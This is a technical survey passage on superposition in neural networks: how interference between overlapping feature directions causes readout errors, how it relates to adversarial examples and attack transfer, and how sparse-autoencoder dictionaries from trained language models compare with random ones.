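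Suppose a topic always activates the same 20 features, each at value 1, and each has an overlap of size 0.032 with an absent feature. If all the overlaps are positive, the absent feature's readout is 0.64 every time the topic comes up. A single active feature with an overlap of 0.64 would cause the same interference, although none of the 20 overlaps is larger than usual. If half the overlaps are negative, the contributions cancel exactly.

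In a random dictionary, the signs of the overlaps are independent of the topics, so these correlations change which features are wrongly detected but not the average number of errors. At a cut-off of 1/2, about 20 absent features are wrongly detected on a typical input. If features occur independently, these 20 change from input to input, but a fixed topic produces the same 20 every time it appears. If those features are as rare as the topic, about half of their detections are false.

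Correlation between feature $i$ itself and the features that interfere with it can be useful. If all active features have the value 1, the average readout of feature $i$ is higher when it is present than when it is absent by

$$1 + \sum_{j \neq i} g_{ij}\,\big[\Pr(j \mid i) - \Pr(j \mid \text{not } i)\big]$$

so a positive overlap with a frequent companion widens the gap. Whether this reduces errors depends on how often the companion appears alone. Suppose the overlap is 0.3 and the companion is present on 70% of the inputs that contain feature $i$. If the two features are equally rare, the best cut-off gives about 0.7 errors per 100 occurrences of feature $i$, half the usual 1.4. If the companion also appears on 1% of the inputs without feature $i$, there are about 2.9 errors, twice the usual number.

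In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Lucas Prieto and colleagues tested how a small network arranges features with realistic correlations. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words. Each of the 1.6 million training samples recorded which of these words occurred in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network, an autoencoder, compressed each sample into a vector with far fewer dimensions, then reconstructed the sample by projecting that vector onto each word's direction, adding a bias and applying a ReLU.

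The network arranged the twelve months in a circle according to how often they occur together, and pointed "Christmas" and "summer" towards the months they occur with. As a result, "December" added to the readout of "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled. No two months were at right angles, but a linear readout still explained 98% of their variance.

This arrangement can make a feature depend on its context. When "Beatles" was the only active word, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real text, related words supplied the missing part, and the reconstruction was better than for the word alone in 81% of the validation samples that contained it. When the related words occurred without "Beatles", the bias and ReLU suppressed the false positive. The arrangement improves reconstruction in the typical case but worsens it in the rare case where a word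 appears without the words that usually accompany it.

A limit on the size of the weights favours this solution. To recover each feature from its own direction, the network needs directions of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. If the feature values span no more dimensions than the layer has, shorter directions are enough, and their squared lengths add up to only the number of dimensions. A direction with squared length 0.3 supplies 30% of its feature's readout, and correlated features supply the rest. Consistent with this, words with related meanings formed clear clusters in 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened in 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay, which penalises large weights.

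In an 800-dimensional autoencoder for lists of words, a linear readout explained at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout. The researchers do not have a complete rule for when each mechanism dominates. The autoencoder is also much simpler than a language model.

### Inputs chosen against the network

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although a person would not. An adversary who can activate whole features makes interference grow in proportion to $k$, but many tiny changes can also be enough to cause a misclassification.

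Suppose an adversary can slightly change the value of every feature, and let $s$ be the square root of the summed squared changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changes to the other features can move an absent feature's readout by at most $s$ times the square root of its summed squared overlaps. That sum is about 100 in the example, so the limit is $10s$. Pushing the readout to 0.67 could therefore take an $s$ of only 0.067, which is 1.5% of the length of the feature vector. If all feature directions were at right angles, changing other features would have no effect. In general, the limit is about $s\sqrt{m/d}$, so it grows with the number of features per dimension. This assumes that the adversary can vary all features independently, which the earlier layers of a real network may prevent.

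Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between superposition and adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested it in both directions in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 small autoencoders with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and used sparsity to control how many features each one stored. Models with more features per dimension were more vulnerable to attacks, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. When Gorton and Lewis trained models to resist attacks, the models stored fewer features per dimension.

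The researchers could test only whether robustness affects superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, because nobody has a way to vary superposition directly in such a network. They used the error of a sparse autoencoder as a proxy for superposition and found that robust versions of the classifier were easier to reconstruct. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351, but a weaker one raised it only to 128. Both results fit the explanation, but the proxy is indirect, because activations that vary along fewer dimensions would also be easier to reconstruct, regardless of how the features overlap.

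Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted from the overlaps what successful attacks should look like. Their small networks had to decide which of several classes had the most evidence, using fewer dimensions than classes. Attacks found by a standard search closely matched the prediction (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with zero for random changes). With as many dimensions as classes, the network kept the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

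The same experiments suggest why attacks often transfer from one network to another. When the classes occurred independently, networks trained from different starting points arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes occurred in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. A correlation pattern that linked all the classes made every network arrange them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

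In these networks, paired classes were at right angles, while the word autoencoder gave related words positive overlaps. The task may explain the difference. Positive interference helps to reconstruct two words that occur together, but it makes competing classes harder to tell apart. Elhage and colleagues also saw more than one outcome in their toy models. Some correlated features merged into one, and features that tended not to occur together were more likely to share dimensions.

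Stevinson and colleagues measured how well overlaps between class directions in image classifiers predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. With ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when they forced the last layer into two dimensions and 0.16 when they gave it ten. The strongest result comes from a severely compressed network that classified only 59% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional network. The ten-dimensional network still had adversarial examples, but overlaps between classes explained little about them. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but do not claim that it is necessary.

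The best-known rival explanation is in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which argues that images contain patterns that predict the correct label well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people, so an attack only has to alter these "non-robust features". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these patterns are, arguing that if they were useful, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples do not use such patterns at all and instead exploit weaknesses specific to one set of weights. Other explanations appeal to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or the shape of decision boundaries.

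Several of these explanations are compatible with interference. If an attack relied on an accidental arrangement of features in one network, it would look like a blind spot of that network. If the data forced the arrangement, the attack would work on many networks. Stevinson and colleagues also suggest that the same feature could be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that matter for a decision, and brittle if it interferes with them.

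*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to join the two accounts. In a toy model with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, training against attacks made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at each of four sparsity levels. With ordinary training, it dropped none at the two sparsest levels. But the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the permitted attacks were scaled to the size of the whole input. An attack could therefore be several times as large as any weak feature, so the network might have dropped these features even without overlap.

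### Many outputs from the same readouts

So far, each wrong readout has counted as one error. If a network computes many outputs from the same readouts, one unusual readout can make many of those outputs wrong at once. The average number of errors can then be high even when the chance of having none is also high.

Li and colleagues analyse this for their pairwise conjunctions, each of which compares the sum of two readouts with a cut-off such as 3/2. With 100,000 features, there are about five billion sums, one for each pair, but they all depend on the same 100,000 readouts.

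With 3,730 dimensions, the example layer would have noise of about 0.07 in each readout, and the bell-curve estimate would give an average of one false conjunction per input. Roughly 84% of inputs would have none, and the others would average about six each. If errors were independent, only about 37% of inputs would have none. The errors cluster because an active feature that reads 1.21, three standard deviations too high, forms a false conjunction with every absent feature that reads above 0.29, and on average about five do.

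One can therefore require either that the expected number of errors goes to zero or that the chance of any error goes to zero. The first requirement is stricter. If the expected number of errors is below 0.01, then fewer than 1% of inputs have an error, but the converse does not hold. Li and colleagues derive sharp thresholds for both requirements, for random dictionaries and random active sets. The table applies their first-order formulas to 100,000 features with 20 active.

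| Requirement | Dimensions, cut-off at 3/2 | Dimensions, best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors goes to zero | 4,640 | 3,130 |
| Chance of any error goes to zero | 4,200 | 2,950 |

As in earlier cases, these formulas overstate the dimensions needed at realistic sizes. The rows differ only modestly here, but they differ by a factor of two when $\ln k$ is negligible compared with $\ln m$. The thresholds are then $16k\ln m$ and $4k\ln m$ for the expected count, and $8k\ln m$ and $2k\ln m$ for the chance of any error.

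The two requirements lead to different thresholds only because pairs share features. The example has about two million pairs of one active and one absent feature. If each pair had its own independent noise, the largest combined noise would be about 7.6 times that of a single readout. But the pairs use only 20 active readouts and 99,980 absent ones, so the worst pair combines the largest noise from each group, for a total of about 7.2 times that of a single readout.

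Li and colleagues ran an extreme simulation with 1,024 active features among $1{,}024^{64}$, a cut-off of 3/2, and 50% more dimensions than at the centre of the transition to error-free outputs. Every conjunction was correct in all 4,096 random draws, but the exact formula for a single pair gave an expected number of errors of about $2.8 \times 10^{19}$.

The two results are consistent. There are about $10^{195}$ pairs with one active member, so the average error rate per pair is still tiny. Seeing no failures in 4,096 draws gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one draw in 1,400 fails. If so, the failing draws must average more than $10^{22}$ errors each to produce the calculated mean.

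Simulation can badly underestimate an average even when the estimate seems precise. Li and colleagues estimated the expected number of errors at 0.063 by sampling, with a standard error of 0.011. The exact value was 0.327, about 24 standard errors higher. The sample contained too few of the rare draws that dominate the mean.

Which requirement matters depends on the use. A training loss that sums all errors gives great weight to the rare inputs on which thousands of outputs fail, whereas a user who needs a fully correct result on most inputs cares about the chance of any error. The two goals also favour slightly different cut-offs. In a simulation with 1,024 active features among $1{,}024^4$, the cut-off designed for error-free outputs succeeded on 3,984 of 4,096 draws, the one designed for a low expected number of errors succeeded on 3,912, and a cut-off at 3/2 succeeded on only two.

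### Telling which case applies

If the feature values and directions are known, the following checks show whether the typical-case estimate can be trusted for feature $i$.

1. Count the feature's false detections per true occurrence and compare the result with $Q(\theta/\sigma)/p_i$, the number expected from ordinary noise. If the two agree, the typical-case law describes this feature's errors, though there may still be too many of them for a rare feature.
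2. If there are clearly more, take the inputs that caused the false detections and sort the contributions $x_j g_{ij}$ by size. If one or two supply most of the reading, the cause is a nearly parallel direction or an unusually large value.
3. If many small contributions add up instead, shuffle each feature's values across the inputs, separately for each feature. This keeps the overlaps, values and frequencies but destroys the correlations. If the excess disappears, features that occur together caused it.
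4. Where many outputs share the same readouts, compare the share of inputs without any error with $e^{-E}$, where $E$ is the average number of errors per input. If errors were independent and rare, the two would be about equal. A much larger share of error-free inputs means that the errors come in bursts, so neither the average nor the error-free share is enough by itself.
5. If someone can study the network and then choose its inputs, error rates measured on ordinary inputs offer no protection, and only a bound that covers every permitted input does.

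## How dictionaries learned from trained networks compare with random ones

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers testing the random-direction model on trained networks have to measure a substitute.

One substitute is the decoder of a sparse autoencoder, the part that rebuilds an activation as a sparse sum of learned directions. These directions make up a dictionary to compare with a random one. The other substitute is a weight matrix of the network itself, such as a language model's output layer, which holds one direction for each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary.

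It is uncertain how closely the decoder's directions match the true ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared nine autoencoders that differed only in their random seed and found that about 35% of the learned features appeared in just one. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Overall statistics may be more reliable than individual directions, because they can agree between runs even when the dictionaries differ.

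A matrix of directions also contains no information about which features are active together. It shows how much two features would interfere if both were active, but some pairs are never active together.

### Typical and largest overlaps

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured overlaps in the output layers of four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They rescaled each token's direction to length 1 and computed the overlap of every pair. The mean-square overlap roughly followed $1/d$, as it does for random directions.

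The mean-square overlap sets the typical noise, so this result supports the $1/d$ in the noise law, at least for tokens. It also rules out extreme crowding, because the mean square would be about ten times as large if all the tokens shared a tenth of the dimensions. But it does not show whether positive and negative overlaps balance, because squares and absolute values have no sign. Liu and colleagues expect a slight lean towards positive overlaps, because a phrase such as "I like" can continue with "cats" or "dogs", which pulls the two tokens' directions together.

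In the toy models, training gave common features slightly longer directions, with mean-square overlaps close to the Welch floor. These directions were much closer to equiangular than random ones. Rare features had shorter directions and overlapped more. Random dictionaries don't reproduce this difference because they are generated without regard to how common each feature is.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features, instead finds each feature's largest absolute overlap with any other feature and averages these maxima over all features. The average is about 0.15 for the benchmark's 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. This describes the worst overlap of a typical feature, and is about four times the root-mean-square overlap of 0.036 but below the worst-case coherence $\mu$ of a random dictionary of this shape, which is about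 0.21.

The average of the maxima shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ and grows only slowly with the number of features, so *SynthSAEBench* has more overlap by this measure than trillions of features would have in a modern language model's much wider layers. For ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions, the average would be about 0.083, a little over half the benchmark's value. The typical overlap would fall further, to less than a third of the benchmark's value, because it does not depend on the number of features. The average of the maxima measures how much one other feature can disturb a given feature in the worst case, not ordinary readout noise. Both measures are calculated here for random directions and do not show how a trained network arranges its own.

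### Leverage and the mean-square floor

Borobia and colleagues compared 40 released dictionaries with random ones. Of the released dictionaries, 24 were sparse autoencoder decoders and 16 were weight matrices that language model layers use to write their results into the main activation. They came from five model families and had 576 to 4,096 dimensions, with 4.5 to 85 features per dimension.

For each dictionary, they calculated the interference that remains when each feature is read with its best linear probe. As in the derivation of the mean-square floor, each probe must respond to its own feature with strength exactly 1, and the interference is the mean of its squared responses to the other features. They divided this interference by the floor, $(m-d)/(d(m-1))$, so the lowest possible ratio is 1.

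The ratio depends on a quantity called leverage. For feature $i$, it is

$$\ell_i = a_i^\top \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j a_j^\top\Big)^{-1} a_i$$

Leverage measures how much of a feature's direction the other features leave free. It is 1 if no combination of the other directions can reproduce $a_i$, in which case some probe reads the feature without interference. It is close to 0 if many other features lie in the same part of the space. If the directions span the space, the leverages add up to $d$, so we can think of the features as sharing the $d$ dimensions.

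The best probe for feature $i$ has squared responses to the other features that add up to $1/\ell_i - 1$. Averaging over features and dividing by the floor gives

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } (1/\ell_i) - 1}{m/d - 1}$$

For a fixed total leverage, the average of $1/\ell_i$ is smallest when every feature has the same leverage, $d/m$. The ratio is then exactly 1. Any unevenness raises it, because moving leverage between two equal features adds more interference to the one that loses leverage than it removes from the other.

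In the earlier example, where half of the 100,000 features share 100 dimensions and the other half share 900, the leverages are 0.002 for the first half and 0.018 for the second, instead of 0.01 for every feature. The squared responses add up to an average of 277 per feature, 2.8 times the 99 that equal leverages would give.

### Forty dictionaries against random controls

Random dictionaries almost reach the floor, because a random draw divides the budget nearly evenly. All 40 trained dictionaries were further from it:

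| Dictionaries | Ratio to the floor | Relative spread of leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 7 random ones, matched in shape | 1.0000 to 1.0005 | 0.005 to 0.020 |
| 40 from trained models | 1.0055 to 1.2018 | 0.090 to 0.469 |
| 10 from a randomly initialised model | 1.0038 to 1.0065 | 0.060 to 0.078 |

(The relative spread is the standard deviation of the leverages divided by their mean.)

A ratio near 1 therefore does not show that training produced an efficient arrangement. Random directions have a ratio closer to 1 than any of these 40 dictionaries, and the useless dictionary described earlier, in which 100 features share each direction, has a ratio of exactly 1.

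The differences have little effect on noise. The largest ratio, 1.2018, belongs to a dictionary for layer 17 of the language model Qwen3-8B. Noise is proportional to the square root of the mean square, so if all features were active independently and equally often, the best linear probes for this dictionary would have about 10% more noise than those for a random one. In the example layer, that would raise the noise from 0.141 to about 0.155. The random model is a good approximation for these dictionaries when estimating only the average size of the noise.

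The noise estimate based on random dictionaries is less accurate for individual features in trained ones. Almost all features in a random dictionary have the same noise. Leverage varies much more in the trained dictionaries, and a feature with half the average leverage has about 40% more noise than average.

The layer also affects the ratio more than the size of the dictionary does. For Qwen3-8B, the ratio fell from 1.2018 at layer 17 to 1.0178 at the last layer, although other models did not show the same pattern. For one layer of Pythia-160M, increasing the number of features per dimension from 5.3 to 85.3 raised the ratio only from 1.067 to 1.073. The spread of leverage rose from 0.28 to 0.47 over the same range, but the ratio is more sensitive to unusually low leverage than to unusually high leverage.

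### Where the extra interference comes from

Fitting a sparse autoencoder might itself divide the dimensions unevenly, whatever the activations contain. Random dictionaries cannot test this explanation because they are not fitted to anything. Borobia and colleagues therefore used two sets of autoencoders released by the research group EleutherAI. One set was trained on activations from the small language model SmolLM2-135M, and the other on activations from a copy of the model with random weights. Both sets used the same training recipe, data and ten layers.

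Across all ten layers, the ratio was at least 1.0105 for the trained model's dictionaries and at most 1.0065 for the untrained copy's. Most of the unevenness therefore comes from what the model has learned, although this evidence rests on a single pair of models. The untrained copy's ratio was still slightly higher than that of the random dictionaries, so the fitting procedure or the structure of the input text may also contribute a little.

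Features that never become active further complicate the comparison, because their directions take a share of the leverage but cause no interference on any real input. Two autoencoders that behave identically can therefore have different ratios. Wide dictionaries are the most likely to contain inactive features. Borobia and colleagues used only the decoder matrices, so they could not remove these features.

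The ratio also describes the best linear probe, which can differ from plain projection, so a dictionary can have the same ratio as a random one and still be much worse for readout by projection. Suppose that all feature directions share a component, as in the earlier example where two features overlapped by 0.025 on average. The leverages are still equal and the ratio is still 1, because the best probe removes most of the shared component. Plain projection leaves it in, which shifts the average reading of an absent feature by 0.5 when 20 features are active.

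### When some feature becomes unrecoverable

The same leverages also give a limit on the number of active features, $k$. For each dictionary, Borobia and colleagues calculated a value of $k$ at which at least one feature can no longer be recovered by any linear probe with a fixed cut-off. This value was between 13 and 45 for the trained dictionaries, and in all 40 cases it was lower than for a random dictionary of the same shape, by 4 to 40.

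A feature is "unrecoverable" here if no probe and cut-off can classify it correctly on every active set of up to $k$ features. One such feature and a few unfavourable active sets are enough for a dictionary to fail, even if those sets never occur in real data. At the numbers of active features at which people use these autoencoders, the test rules out nearly every feature of the random dictionaries too. The limits are worst cases, as Borobia and colleagues stress, and do not predict how often a readout fails on ordinary text.

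They also do not independently confirm the first result, because both the ratio and the limit come from the leverages. The study does not test whether dictionaries with lower limits are worse at reconstructing activations or steering a model's behaviour.

### How the training loss changes the directions

Released dictionaries do not show which training choices shape them, so Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks. In the main experiment, each network had $d$ neurons for $m = 2d$ sparse features. Some networks minimised the sum of squared errors (an $L^2$ loss), and others the sum of the fourth powers of the errors (an $L^4$ loss).

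The fourth power heavily penalizes neglecting any one feature. An error of 1 on a single feature adds about as much to the $L^2$ loss as errors of 0.32 on each of ten features, but about ten times as much to the $L^4$ loss.

The two losses produced very different dictionaries. The limit in the table is the value that $k$ must stay below for some linear probe and cut-off to work for every feature on every active set.

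| $d$ | Ratio, $L^2$ | Ratio, $L^4$ | Ratio, random | Limit, $L^4$ | Limit, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.0099 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.0049 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

With the $L^2$ loss, the limit stayed between 1.00 and 1.07, so at least one feature became unrecoverable as soon as two features could be active. Some features in these networks had much shorter directions than others, and combinations of the longer directions can easily reproduce a short one. The large $L^2$ ratios are not directly comparable with those of the released dictionaries, because Borobia and colleagues rescaled every released direction to length 1 before measuring it.

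The $L^4$ networks did better than random dictionaries. At $d = 400$, the ratio improves by only about a quarter of a percent, but the limit on active features rises from 8.9 to 10.5. The measures can differ because the ratio averages over features, while the limit depends on the worst feature.

The benefit of training may not last at larger widths. The limit for random dictionaries grew almost exactly like $\sqrt{d}$, as in the square-root bottleneck, while the limit for $L^4$ networks grew like $d^{0.41}$. The gap between them widened from 1.3 at 50 dimensions to 1.8 at 200, then narrowed to 1.6 at 400. However, all the networks trained for the same number of steps, so the widest may have needed more training. Doubling the number of features to $4d$ lowered the limit for $L^4$ networks from 8.0 to 5.6 at 200 dimensions.

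Another experiment shows that minimizing average interference does not always minimize the training loss, which may be why a network has more interference than necessary. Borobia and colleagues froze a random 100-dimensional dictionary and trained only the readout. The trained readout had 1.9 times the mean-square interference of the best linear probes, but its training loss was lower by a factor of 4.7. When the dictionary was trained too, the network reached a low loss with interference only 2% above the minimum for its directions.

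### Overlaps between features that are active together

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combined overlaps with data on when features are active. For features $i$ and $j$ with values $x_i$ and $x_j$, they define effective interference as

$$I_{ij} = \langle a_i, a_j \rangle\,\mathbb{E}[x_i x_j]$$

where the average runs over all inputs. It equals the overlap, times the share of inputs on which both features are active, times the average product of their values on those inputs. Two nearly parallel directions therefore have no effective interference if the features are never active together. Worst-case coherence can be a very loose guide for the same reason, because the pair with the largest overlap may hardly ever occur on one input.

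Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 40 active at a time. Their simplest design had no bias and used each feature's own direction as its probe. During training, the squared overlaps across the whole dictionary rose, but the squared effective interference rose to a peak and then fell. This happened because features that were often active together moved closer to right angles, while other pairs came to overlap more. Measuring only the overlaps would therefore have suggested that interference was getting worse.

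They also derived the pressure toward smaller overlap for two active features. A small training step that reduces reconstruction error shrinks the squared overlap of the two directions in proportion to its current size, but only on inputs where both features are active. The calculation does not cover more than two active features, but the experiments showed the same tendency with 40.

The pattern changed when the encoder could learn probes that differed from the feature directions. Features that were often active together then tended to have positive overlaps, but each feature's probe hardly responded to the other features that were often active with it. Costa and Tolooshams thus found in learned autoencoders the distinction that Garg and colleagues drew between the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it. For such an autoencoder, overlaps between decoder directions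 overstate the interference that the encoder receives.

These positive overlaps depart clearly from the random model. The squared length of a reconstructed activation is the sum of the features' own squared values plus a cross term for every pair of active features. In a random dictionary, positive and negative cross terms cancel on average. In the autoencoders with separate probes, the two kinds of cross term together amounted to 40–50% of the squared length, and the positive ones outweighed the negative ones by 15–25%. The total is consistent with random directions, since 40 equally strong features with random directions would give about 112%, and unequal values would lower that figure. But random directions would not produce so large an excess of positive terms.

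The excess fits what *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports for correlated words in a small autoencoder, where related features supported each other's readouts. But the overlap may not improve the reconstruction because, as Costa and Tolooshams note, the sign of a cross term shows only whether two contributions lengthen or shorten the result.

### What happens as more features become active

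The square-root law predicts that noise doubles when four times as many features are active. Liu and colleagues varied the average number of active features from 1 to about 7.5 in toy models with 1,000 features and 63 dimensions. The total squared error grew roughly in proportion to this number, as the law predicts. This is weak support because a fixed error on each active feature would produce the same growth.

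Costa and Tolooshams trained a separate autoencoder on real activations for each value of $k$. With larger $k$, pairs of features were active together more often, but the products of their values were smaller. In most designs, the average size of the overlaps also fell. As a result, the balance of positive and negative interference followed no consistent trend. The average frequency of joint activity closely matched $k(k-1)/(m(m-1))$, the value for active sets drawn uniformly at random. The average over all pairs has this value whenever exactly $k$ of the $m$ features are active on every input, so the match is not evidence of independence.

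These experiments do not test the square-root law, for two reasons. Each value of $k$ used a new dictionary, so the directions changed along with the number of active features. Effective interference also counts only pairs in which both features are active, while most false positives come from absent features.

A direct test would keep one dictionary fixed, sort real inputs by the energy of their active features, and check whether the readouts of absent features spread out in proportion to $\lVert x \rVert/\sqrt{d}$. It would need an autoencoder whose number of active features can vary between inputs. There appears to be no published test of this kind on a language model's activations.
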